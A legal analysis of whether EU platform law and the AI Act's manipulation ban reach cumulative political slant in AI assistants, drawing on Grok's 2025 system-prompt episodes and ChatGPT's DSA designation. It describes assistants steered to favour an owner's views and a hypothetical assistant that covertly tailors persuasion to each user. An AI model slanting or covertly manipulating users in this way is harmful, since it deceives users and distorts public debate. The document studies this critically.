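# Whether platform and AI law can reach cumulative persuasive slant from AI assistants

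## What slant in AI assistants is and which laws might apply

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, that answer questions and do tasks for the public. People also ask them political questions, such as what a party stands for or whether a tax is fair. An answer can favour one side without containing anything false. Slant is a consistent lean in an assistant's answers towards some political or moral views over others. A single lopsided answer may be chance, since assistants often word their replies to the same question differently. Slant shows up across many questions, or many repetitions of one.

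Any finding of slant depends on a baseline, the standard of balance used to judge the answers. The baseline might be the midpoint between the main parties, the spread of opinion in the population or the weight of published research, and the same answer can count as slanted under one but not another. In June 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that claim, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Someone who uses research as the baseline would consider the answer accurate, though it may seem partisan to someone who wants the two camps treated alike.

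Cumulative slant is slant whose effect comes from many small influences, over time or across many users, rather than from any single answer. One person may ask an assistant hundreds of questions a year and get the same mild framing each time. Or a very small effect may be multiplied across a very large audience. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). If slant changed the mind of one in a thousand of them on some question (an invented rate, for illustration), about 159,000 people would hold a different view, and nobody could trace the change to a particular answer.

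### What slant is not

Slant overlaps with several things the law already deals with but is distinct from each of them. Disinformation is the closest. EDMO's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from a European network that studies digital media, found that the dominant EU definitions require verifiably false or misleading content, a potential to harm society, and intentional spreading for gain. A slanted answer can consist entirely of true statements and still favour one side through the facts it puts first and the facts it leaves out. The European Commission's *Online disinformation* defines misinformation in a way that does not require harmful intent, but the content must still be false or misleading.

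The Commission's 2018 action plan, quoted in Defense.info's *The EU Commission's Action Plan Against Disinformation* (2019), also did not count "clearly identified partisan news and commentary" as disinformation. That exemption fits a party newspaper well but an assistant badly, because users generally take an assistant's answers as information and no label identifies them as partisan.

Illegal content is material that itself breaks the law, such as incitement to hatred. An answer that presents the case against rent control slightly more favourably than the case for it breaks no law. Paid advertising has a sponsor, so the law can require a label and a public record of who paid. OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that it would allow advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, and those rules can apply to the advertisements, but a slant in the answers themselves has no sponsor to name. A one-off deception,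 such as a false polling date, misleads a particular person at a particular moment, and a court can compare the statement with the facts.

Four features make cumulative slant hard for law to handle. The first is that each answer is lawful. Much of the law on online content works item by item: someone reports a post, someone assesses it, and the service removes it or leaves it up. Cumulative slant offers no single unlawful item to remove, and a rule against arguing for lower taxes, for example, would be censorship.

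No single answer does noticeable harm. Legal tests often contain a threshold, such as significant harm, and an authority that examines answers one at a time may never find one that crosses it. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether the authority is allowed to consider the answers' combined effect.

Developers can also produce a slant that nobody in the company intended or noticed, and a rule that requires intent would not cover it. There may also be no identifiable victim. A user whose opinions have drifted does not know it and could hardly show what they would otherwise have thought. Any harm falls on public debate or on an election, so there is no obvious person to sue, and enforcement is left to public regulators.

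### How a lean gets into an assistant

Companies build assistants in stages, and slant can enter at each one. In the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up the opinions in that text along with the grammar. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made this point about unfiltered online data in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The mix of text also affects the slant. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, cites an expert who said Grok's training material included posts from X, Musk's social network. Musk also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train on, and the replies included the claim that exposure to second-hand smoke is not real.

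The next stage is human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. If the raters share a political outlook, or if their instructions reward a certain tone on certain subjects, the model can absorb that as well. Many developers also write rules of conduct, such as setting out several sides of a contested question, and train the model to follow them. Such a rule does not remove the problem of the baseline, because somebody has to decide which questions count as contested. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that "all models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences".

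The system prompt is the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Users do not normally see it. Changes to it take effect at once and cost almost nothing, whereas retraining is slow and expensive. However, Hall thinks models do not precisely understand their prompts, so a short instruction can have effects well beyond its wording.

Finally, an assistant that searches the web must select, rank and cite sources. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) cite a figure of 46 percent for the share of ChatGPT queries that use search. They also note that OpenAI draws on outside search providers and partner content, and that publishers can opt out of its results. If publishers with one political leaning opted out more often than others, the answers could become slanted without any change to the model or its prompt.

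Slant from a system prompt leaves different evidence than slant from training. A system prompt is a written text with a date and an author recorded somewhere in the company's files. Slant from training is spread across billions of numerical parameters, and even the developer may know of it only from testing the model's answers.

### Three test cases

Three cases cover most of what people worry about, and they raise different legal problems.

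In Case A, the assistant learns an unintended slant in training. The developer collected text, hired raters and wrote rules in good faith, but the finished assistant still favours one side on an issue such as immigration. This case has all four awkward features.

In Case B, the company's owner wants the assistant to favour certain views and has staff write that into the system prompt or the training. Each answer is still lawful and mild, but the lean is now intentional, and a document probably records that intent.

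Case C is a concealed lean tailored to each user. The assistant uses what it has learned about a person from earlier conversations to frame its answers in the way most likely to move that person towards the favoured view, and it does not disclose this. A worried parent and a small-business owner would get different arguments for the same conclusion. Outside testers with new accounts might miss the lean, because the assistant would have no earlier conversations to draw on.

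### Grok in 2025

The best-documented real events near case B concern Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said Musk had no part in it, and the company reversed the change once users pointed it out.

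Tests in April found that Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed since. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) takes this as a sign that xAI may have been steering answers by other means, such as further training. The evidence is suggestive at most, because an assistant's answers also depend on the web pages it finds.

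On 14 May Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and television. In a statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policies. In a passage that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, the company added that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish its system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

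Over the 4 July weekend, xAI openly changed Grok's prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that one reply from those days called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, and xAI took it offline for a time.

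xAI blamed that episode on an update made late on 7 July, not on the new prompt. According to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the lines that the company held responsible. They included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

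The less obvious shift in Grok's political answers around the time of its Hitler posts is a better example of slant than the posts themselves. Everyone noticed the posts within hours, and several European countries make it a crime to praise Nazism or deny the Holocaust. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the successive system prompts xAI had used. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses that ran without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

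Some of the changes followed Musk's own complaints. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The xAI example fits case B well but not perfectly. xAI attributes the February and May changes to failures of control over staff, not to instructions from the owner. The company made the July edits itself after the owner complained publicly, but it published its prompts, so anyone could see part of the cause. The answers also moved left on social issues, which shows that an owner's instruction does not necessarily produce the intended lean. Forty-one questions are a small sample, but the reporters could tie changes in the answers to particular instructions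 by changing the prompt and asking the same questions again, which is not possible in case A.

### The laws that might apply

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation 2022/2065, governs online intermediaries, which are services that carry, store or help people find other people's content. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections. The duties already apply to services designated earlier, and they will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027 because the Commission designated it in August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

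The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers AI systems and the models they are built on. It binds providers, who offer a system under their own name after developing it or having it developed, and deployers, who use a system professionally. Its ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates enforcement of the ban from August 2025, while Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) dates the powers of national market surveillance authorities from 2 August 2026. On either date, these authorities can now act in countries that have set them up.

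Two other parts of the AI Act matter for assistants. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and makers of the most capable models have extra duties concerning model-level systemic risk, which is a separate concept from systemic risk under the DSA. The rules for high-risk uses, including systems intended to influence how people vote, will apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) attributes that date to amendments in 2026.

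Election law mostly regulates campaigns. The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising binds sponsors, publishers and the firms that place advertisements, and most of it has applied since October 2025. National laws on campaign spending and conduct add duties for parties and candidates. Few of these rules mention AI assistants. The Dutch data protection authority has, however, warned voters against taking voting advice from chatbots.

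Consumer law applies to any business that deals with consumers, including AI companies. Two such laws in force are the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which forbids misleading and aggressive practices that distort people's decisions as consumers, and the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices.

Rules on impartiality and viewpoint vary most from country to country. Britain's Communications Act 2003 requires licensed broadcasters to treat political controversies with due impartiality, but it does not apply to AI assistants. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 forbids large media intermediaries from discriminating unfairly against journalistic content. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts what the government may demand of private speakers, while a July 2025 executive order requires language models bought by federal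 agencies to be ideologically neutral. China's 2023 measures on generative AI go furthest, requiring services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

Opinion is divided on whether and how the law should address slant. Vermeulen and Lemoine, like Lorente and Gardhouse, read the DSA broadly. On such a reading, a designated service must already assess slant that affects elections or civic discourse as a risk. Many lawyers think the AI Act's ban on manipulation, though it seems more direct, does not reach ordinary slant. Some would therefore rely on the duties of model makers and on consumer law, which can hold a company to its own claims of neutrality, while others would leave influence on voting to election law. Sceptics think the state should leave lawful slant alone, because a government that can correct an assistant's politics can also impose its own. Others want direct duties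 of impartiality or pluralism, like those in broadcasting. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts: how much slanted answers change opinions and for how long, whether anyone can measure slant against a baseline that opponents would accept, and whether a regulator could prove a breach and order a remedy without prescribing views.

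## The case that the Digital Services Act already covers slant

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its drafters did not have AI assistants in mind. People who think it covers slant anyway point to its strictest duties. Besides setting rules on particular illegal posts, the DSA requires each of the largest services to assess the harm it may do to society as a whole service, and to address that harm. That approach suits slant, which can't be detected from a single answer.

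### What the largest services must do

Article 34(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" in the EU "stemming from the design or functioning of their service and its related systems", including algorithms, or from how people use the service. Every assessment must include four groups of risks, two of which are relevant to slant.

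Point (b) concerns negative effects on fundamental rights, among them "freedom of expression and information, including the freedom and pluralism of the media". It also covers the right to non-discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds including political opinion. Point (c) concerns "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

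Cumulative slant is hard to address under most laws because it is lawful, made up of tiny effects, often unintended and without an identifiable victim. None of these features takes a service outside Article 34. Under Recital 84, an explanatory passage before the articles, services should also consider information that is "not illegal, but contributes to the systemic risks". The provider assesses the whole service rather than single answers, so it has to add up effects too small to notice in one conversation. The factors suggested in Recital 79 include how many people a risk could affect and how hard the damage would be to undo. Article 34 does not depend on intent. The Commission supervises the duty, so no victim has to come forward. The article also covers "foreseeable" effects, so a provider cannot wait for proof that slant changed an election.

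A service must first assess the listed risks. It must do so when the rules start to apply to it, at least once a year after that, and before it introduces any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. It must consider how its recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system" influence the risks, along with its terms and conditions and its use of data. It must also take account of differences between regions and languages, which matters for assistants because their slant may differ between German and Hungarian.

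Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a service has found. Its examples include changing the design of the service, testing and adapting its algorithms, and strengthening internal checks. To reduce slant, a provider might test each new version of its model with matched questions about rival parties, rewrite a system prompt that tilts the answers, or cite sources from several camps. A provider could do these things without the Commission declaring any answer right or wrong. Article 35 also requires services to give particular weight to the effect of their measures on fundamental rights, so a provider could not simply suppress one side's arguments to achieve balance.

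Article 37 requires the service to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the service has met its duties, not whether its answers are balanced. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them, and gives a wider group of researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service.

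The weak point in the argument is the word "negative". The DSA defines neither civic discourse nor damage to it. Few people would say that a left-leaning newspaper harms civic discourse, and the provider of a mildly slanted assistant could defend itself the same way. Lorente and Gardhouse give a reason to treat assistants differently. A search engine prompts people to look through several sources, and a social network shows them a mix of views, however curated, while ChatGPT gives one coherent answer in a confidently neutral tone. They argue that users therefore compare and question less, which could over time distort how people absorb facts and weigh dissenting views.

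This account describes how slanted answers could cause harm but does not measure that harm. A plausible account is probably enough for the duty to assess, since Article 34 covers foreseeable effects. It does not establish how much a provider must do after the assessment, because the Act ties both the assessment and the measures to the risk's severity and probability.

Recital 84 is also weaker support than it first appears, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves. This one also singles out "misleading or deceptive content, including disinformation", so a provider could argue that the drafters had falsehoods in mind. Deceptive content is better read as an example, since under the recital, providers should pay it particular attention but their duty is not limited to it.

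### The designation of ChatGPT

These duties bind only services that the European Commission has designated. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

The decision rested on OpenAI's own count of its users. OpenAI counted an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission* reports. Lorente and Gardhouse give 120.4 million for the six months to 30 September 2025. Both figures are far above the 45 million threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such counts without endorsing the method behind them.

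In a single paragraph of reasoning, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", an AI system that responds to users' prompts and queries, including by searching the web, and concluded that it qualifies as an online search engine. In *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), Tobias Mast of the German media institute Leibniz-HBI called the classification reasonable but noted on 3 September that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission, and OpenAI in its own transparency reports, had already treated ChatGPT as an online search engine since 2024, with the general duties that this entails.

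OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the stricter duties. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while PPC Land puts it at the end of December, four months after the announcement. As of early December 2026, OpenAI therefore does not yet have to produce a risk assessment. Once it does, the Commission will supervise it together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI has its EU base in Dublin.

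### Whether a service that writes its own answers is a search engine

The designation is sound only if ChatGPT meets the definition of a search engine in Article 3(j). The article defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter a query on any subject and search "in principle, all websites", and that returns relevant information "in any format".

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT meets the definition of a search engine when web search is switched on, because it finds information across the web and delivers it, though in prose rather than as a list of links. It still qualifies if some publishers opt out of its results, because the words "in principle" in the definition allow for gaps. Even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches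 the web and merges the results with its existing knowledge as one way of providing a search engine. The recital is good evidence of how EU legislators understood the term in 2024, when they had ChatGPT in mind, but a recital in a later law cannot change a definition in an earlier one.

In *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi add an argument from the Commission's practice. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, it took a "functional approach" to the word "provider", putting substance over formal classification. They think the same approach should decide what counts as a search engine, though they acknowledged in February 2026 that no court had yet applied Article 3(j) to generative AI.

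The more serious objection is that a generative system may not be an "intermediary". Marco Bassini of Tilburg University argues in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the law presumes an intermediary is essentially neutral towards the content it handles and has no editorial responsibility for it. A generative system, however, produces most of its content itself. The phrase "in any format" may allow a search engine to summarise other people's pages, but Bassini thinks it is less clear that the phrase covers something closer to editorial work.

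Oster and Busch (2026) make the point more strongly in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's media regulators written in June, before the designation. They argue that an AI answer is normally the provider's own content, even when it only condenses a Wikipedia article into bullet points, because the summary does not appear in the original. A service that offers its own content does not mediate between others, so on a strict reading the DSA would not apply at all. Oster and Busch warn that Commission action under the DSA would be open to legal challenge.

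Oster and Busch also give the best reply. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission added search engines to the DSA during their final negotiations. An earlier EU regulation on how platforms treat business users defines a search engine as a "digital service", without requiring it to be an intermediary. The Digital Markets Act, adopted in the same autumn as the DSA, borrows that definition. Oster and Busch doubt that legislators wanted "search engine" to mean different things in two companion laws. They think the drafters had to call search engines intermediaries because the DSA covers only intermediaries. Calling them that made no difference in 2022, since search engines did little more than link to other people's pages.

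The case for designating ChatGPT with web search is stronger than the case against. Its answers draw on live web pages and link to them, and the purpose of the DSA favours including a service that people use in place of Google. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The DSA's definition of a search engine fits an assistant much less well when it answers without web search, so bringing ordinary chat under the DSA requires another legal basis. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a model trained on much of the internet stores and retrieves knowledge in a way that resembles an index. They cite Hernandez and colleagues, who found that for many factual relations a fairly simple mathematical operation inside the model approximates looking up the answer. But a person who gets an answer from the model's parameters has not searched any website. Oster and Busch conclude that the original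 ChatGPT, which had no web access, could not have counted as a search engine. The DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users also refers to indexed information, which Lorente and Gardhouse admit is a potential problem for their reading. The designation also rests on a count of 159.1 million users of the search function.

### Whether the duties extend to chat without a web search

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report suggesting that a request to name the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. If so, the designation would leave out the conversations in which slant is most likely to matter. If ChatGPT searches the web for about 46 percent of queries, the figure Lorente and Gardhouse cite, more than half of queries would fall outside the designation. According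 to MLex, a cross-party group of Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps.

Vermeulen and Lemoine base their argument on Article 34(1), which covers a service "and its related systems". They think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. PPC Land reports that designation also lets the Commission investigate the functions behind a service and any related system. It notes that ChatGPT has no fixed boundary between the assistant, its web search, its memory and its advertising.

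The Act does not define "related system", but chat and search in ChatGPT are related on any ordinary meaning of the word. Users type into the same box, and ChatGPT automatically determines whether to search the web. If the Act covered only answers that involve a search, two people could ask the same question about rent control and, without knowing it, get one answer that the Act covers and one that it doesn't. OpenAI could also reduce its duties by having ChatGPT search less often, which would be an odd result for a law about risks to the public.

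Earlier designations are ambiguous precedents. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which they take as a sign that a designation decision need not separate out every function. But the example also shows that a designated app can contain a large part that was not a basis for its designation. Similarly, the Commission based its January 2026 designation of WhatsApp on Channels, a feature for public broadcasts. A provider could argue that private chats with an assistant resemble private messages. The comparison is loose, though, because Snapchat messages contain what users write to each other, whereas OpenAI's own system produces every answer in ChatGPT, whether or not it searched the web.

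A fallback argument applies even if chat is not a related system. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the design of a general-purpose model, from its training data to the ranking of its output, directly affects the information that search users receive. OpenAI would have to examine the model to assess the search function. A slant the model picked up in training would tend to appear in both search answers and ordinary chat, and retraining the model to correct the search answers would probably change its chat answers too.

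The fallback of assessing the search function alone would leave a gap. If the company gave the assistant one system prompt for answers that use the web and another for answers that do not, the assessment would miss a slant written only into the second prompt. The broader reading of "related systems" would close this gap and is more faithful to the text, but the Commission did not say in its press release whether it shares that reading.

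### Whether rules for other people's content fit an assistant's own words

Even if ChatGPT is a search engine, much of the DSA assumes that someone other than the service wrote the content. People can report illegal posts, and users whose posts are removed are entitled to reasons and can complain. The best-known provisions, in Articles 4 to 6, shield intermediaries from liability for information their users provide. Mast says that the Act suits ChatGPT in principle, but some provisions fit imperfectly because chatbots create their own content.

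German courts have already ruled on whether an automated system's output counts as the company's own content. Oster and Busch begin with a 2013 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice treated the suggestions in Google's search box as Google's own content, since Google's program had connected the words. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich took the same view of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Oster and Busch conclude that the liability shield does not directly protect AI answers.

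Stan sees this as a reason for the label the Commission chose. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its output is third-party material and might have given OpenAI the liability shield. Stan may be right about that effect, but the search engine label does not fully remove the difficulty. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines, like platforms, are a type of hosting service under the DSA. They also leave open whether a shield designed for other people's content makes sense for systems that generate their own.

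The Act's liability shield hardly matters for slant, because it concerns illegal content and slanted answers are lawful. The provisions on reporting posts and giving reasons matter little for the same reason. The relevant provisions are Articles 34 and 35, which refer to the design and functioning of a service regardless of who wrote the words. If anything, they suit an assistant better than a social network. X can say that it only ranks posts its users write, whereas OpenAI trains the model, writes the system prompt and generates the answer, so a lean in the answer stems directly from the design of the service.

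Recital 84 refers to services that disseminate or amplify content, wording that reflects the Act's origin in platform regulation. Vermeulen and Lemoine apply it to the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. This works well for an answer that favours one camp's newspapers, but less well for an answer that cites no sources. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT does not amplify posts as social media do, and instead trace its risks to its opaque design, the information gap between the system and its user, and persuasion that it can tailor to each person on a large scale. All of these come under "design or functioning" in Article 34, regardless of the recital's emphasis.

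Point (b) protects the freedom and pluralism of the media, but this is a narrow ground for covering slant because most of the concern so far has been about publishers losing readers. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using the DSA's access rules to investigate whether AI Overviews undermine pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. An assistant could send plenty of traffic to a wide range of newspapers and still summarise them all with the same lean, a problem that fits more naturally under civic discourse.

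The objection about own content is strongest as a question of scope. If the Court of Justice held that a service which writes its own answers is not an intermediary, Articles 34 and 35 would not apply to it, and neither would the rest of the Act. The German ruling of 2013 suggests that judges need not be so strict. The Federal Court of Justice held that autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, but required Google to check them only after someone had complained, much as it would have required of a company that hosts other people's posts. Oster and Busch read this as applying the rules for intermediaries by analogy, and think the same reasoning could, with some changes, apply to AI search.

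### Which assistants the Act covers

Whether the strictest duties apply depends on where a person uses an assistant as well as on who made it.

| Assistant | Position under Articles 34 and 35 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Covered directly from January 2027, with doubt about chat that does not search the web |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search | Covered now, as part of a designated search engine |
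| Copilot answers in Bing | Probably covered now, as part of a designated search engine |
| Grok on X | Covered now, as part of a designated platform |
| Grok's own app and website, the Gemini app, Claude | Apparently not covered |

Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission accepts the indirect route, under which large AI models can fall under the DSA when a company builds them into a service that is already designated. A Commission source in the article contrasts ChatGPT, which resembles a search engine, with Grok, which is part of a social network. Oster and Busch reach the same result for Google. They argue that AI Overviews and AI Mode, a chat-style way of searching, remain part of Google Search because they rely on its ordinary crawling, indexing and ranking and provide links.

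The last row of the table is an inference. PPC Land lists only three designated search engines: Google Search with 364 million monthly users in the EU, ChatGPT with 159.1 million and Bing with 119 million. Claude and the separate Gemini app are not on that list and are not part of a designated service when people use them on their own. Google would therefore have to assess slant in its AI model when the model answers in AI Mode but not when it answers in the Gemini app. The same applies to Grok, which would be covered on X but not in its own app. A web-searching assistant can be designated if it passes 45 million monthly users in the EU, but these articles do not cover slant in a smaller one.

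Grok is also the only assistant the Commission has formally investigated under the DSA. The investigation, opened in January 2026, also covers X's recommender systems. According to PPC Land, it was prompted by fears about child safety, so it may not produce a ruling on political answers. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) still treats the investigation, along with ChatGPT's designation, as part of the DSA's expansion into generative AI.

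The providers of Google Search, Bing and X have had to assess their services' risks every year since 2023. The DSA also requires them to publish the results after the auditors report, with confidential passages removed. These reports are the closest thing to a precedent for OpenAI. Each company initially decides how to describe its risks, and it could place slant in AI answers under civic discourse, pluralism or accuracy in general.

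The Commission can reject the company's description, however. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. A company's report therefore would not settle whether the DSA covers slant. Even a report that discussed slant would show only that one company accepted that the DSA covers it. The first services to be designated made their assessments in the summer of 2023 and published them in late 2024. On that timetable, OpenAI's report would be published in 2028.

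### The three test cases

The DSA argument is strongest in case A, where the lean arose in training and nobody intended it. OpenAI would have to look for such a lean, because an effect on civic discourse is foreseeable even if nobody intended it. If tests showed that ChatGPT favoured one side on immigration, the company would have to judge how serious this was and respond in proportion. It would break the law if it failed to look, or if it found a serious problem and did nothing, but not merely because the assistant leaned. A careful assessment that rated a mild lean as a small risk, followed by a modest correction in the next version of the model, might well satisfy both articles. The company would also choose the baseline for its tests, at least initially, since the DSA does not supply one.

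In case B the owner orders the lean. Article 34 covers the design of a service, including deliberate choices like this one. The DSA also makes the facts easier to establish, because a designated service must keep the documents behind its risk assessments for three years and must explain the logic and testing of its algorithms if the Commission asks. The owner's instruction is less certain to need its own assessment before it takes effect, because that duty concerns new functions with a critical impact, and a new line in a system prompt is hardly a function in the usual sense. But Grok's prompts in July 2025 show that a few lines can shift a large share of an assistant's political answers.

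X already had these duties by then, and Grok was replying to users on the platform. So on the broad reading, X should have assessed the effect of those edits on civic discourse no later than its next yearly review. Mitigation is harder, because a company would have to reduce an effect that its owner wants, and the owner could call the lean an editorial choice protected by freedom of expression. How far the Commission may act against lawful views is disputed, and the argument from Articles 34 and 35 does not settle that question.

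Case C, the concealed lean that adapts to each user, depends most on the unsettled points. The assistant would draw on its memory of earlier conversations, many of which involved no web search. If memory and chat count as related systems, Article 34 applies to them, and the provider's use of personal data is one of the factors the provider must consider. Treating users differently because of their political opinions might also count as a negative effect on the right to non-discrimination. If only the search function is covered, most of the tailoring could fall outside Article 34.

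Bassini points out that designated services must also offer at least one version of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling, which might help here. It is unclear when a chatbot contains a recommender system. If personalised answers did count, users could switch the tailoring off, and this remedy would not depend on which views the assistant had favoured. Detecting slant would be harder, because researchers' right to publicly accessible data is of little use for private conversations. They would need approved access to OpenAI's internal data.

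## The case that the AI Act's ban on manipulation stops short of slant

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA bind only services that the Commission has designated, and perhaps only some of the conversations on them. The AI Act's ban on manipulation has neither limit. It applies to an assistant with a thousand users as well as to ChatGPT, whether or not an answer draws on the web. The ban concerns AI systems that lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, which is also the worry about slant. But a system breaks the ban only if it meets several demanding conditions at once, and ordinary slant fails at least two of them.

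### The four conditions

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that relies on subliminal techniques, which work outside people's conscious awareness, or on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm.

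The fullest guide to this provision is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published an approved draft on 4 February 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines in July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The versions in all official EU languages date from 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

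Paragraph 60 of the February text divides the ban into four conditions:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

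A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum treats this link as a fifth condition because the Commission analyses it separately. The ban applies only to systems that meet all of these conditions.

In paragraph 57, the European Commission calls for a narrow reading of all the bans in Article 5, on the grounds that violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Only the second reason supports this, since courts commonly read rules with heavy penalties narrowly. If a practice gravely damages freedom, one might expect a broad reading of the rule against it.

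Every assistant on sale in the EU meets the first condition. Paragraph 39 confirms that the bans apply to general-purpose systems, and paragraph 40 gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot, whose provider should build in safeguards before launch. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that "use" covers any time after a system reaches the market, so a new line in a system prompt could bring an assistant under the ban years after its launch. The ban can also apply to the Gemini app, Claude and Grok's own app, which appear to fall outside the DSA's strictest duties.

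### Whether slant is a covered technique

The European Commission's definition of subliminal techniques, one of the three kinds, covers more than images that flash past too quickly to notice. In paragraph 65, the Commission includes influence whose presence, workings or effects a person is unaware of, and it mentions effects on "value- and opinion-formation" as well as on decisions. Someone who reads slanted answers for a year may never notice the slant, even though they see every word. One of the Commission's examples is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. An assistant does something similar if it always puts one side's best argument first and leaves out the other side's.

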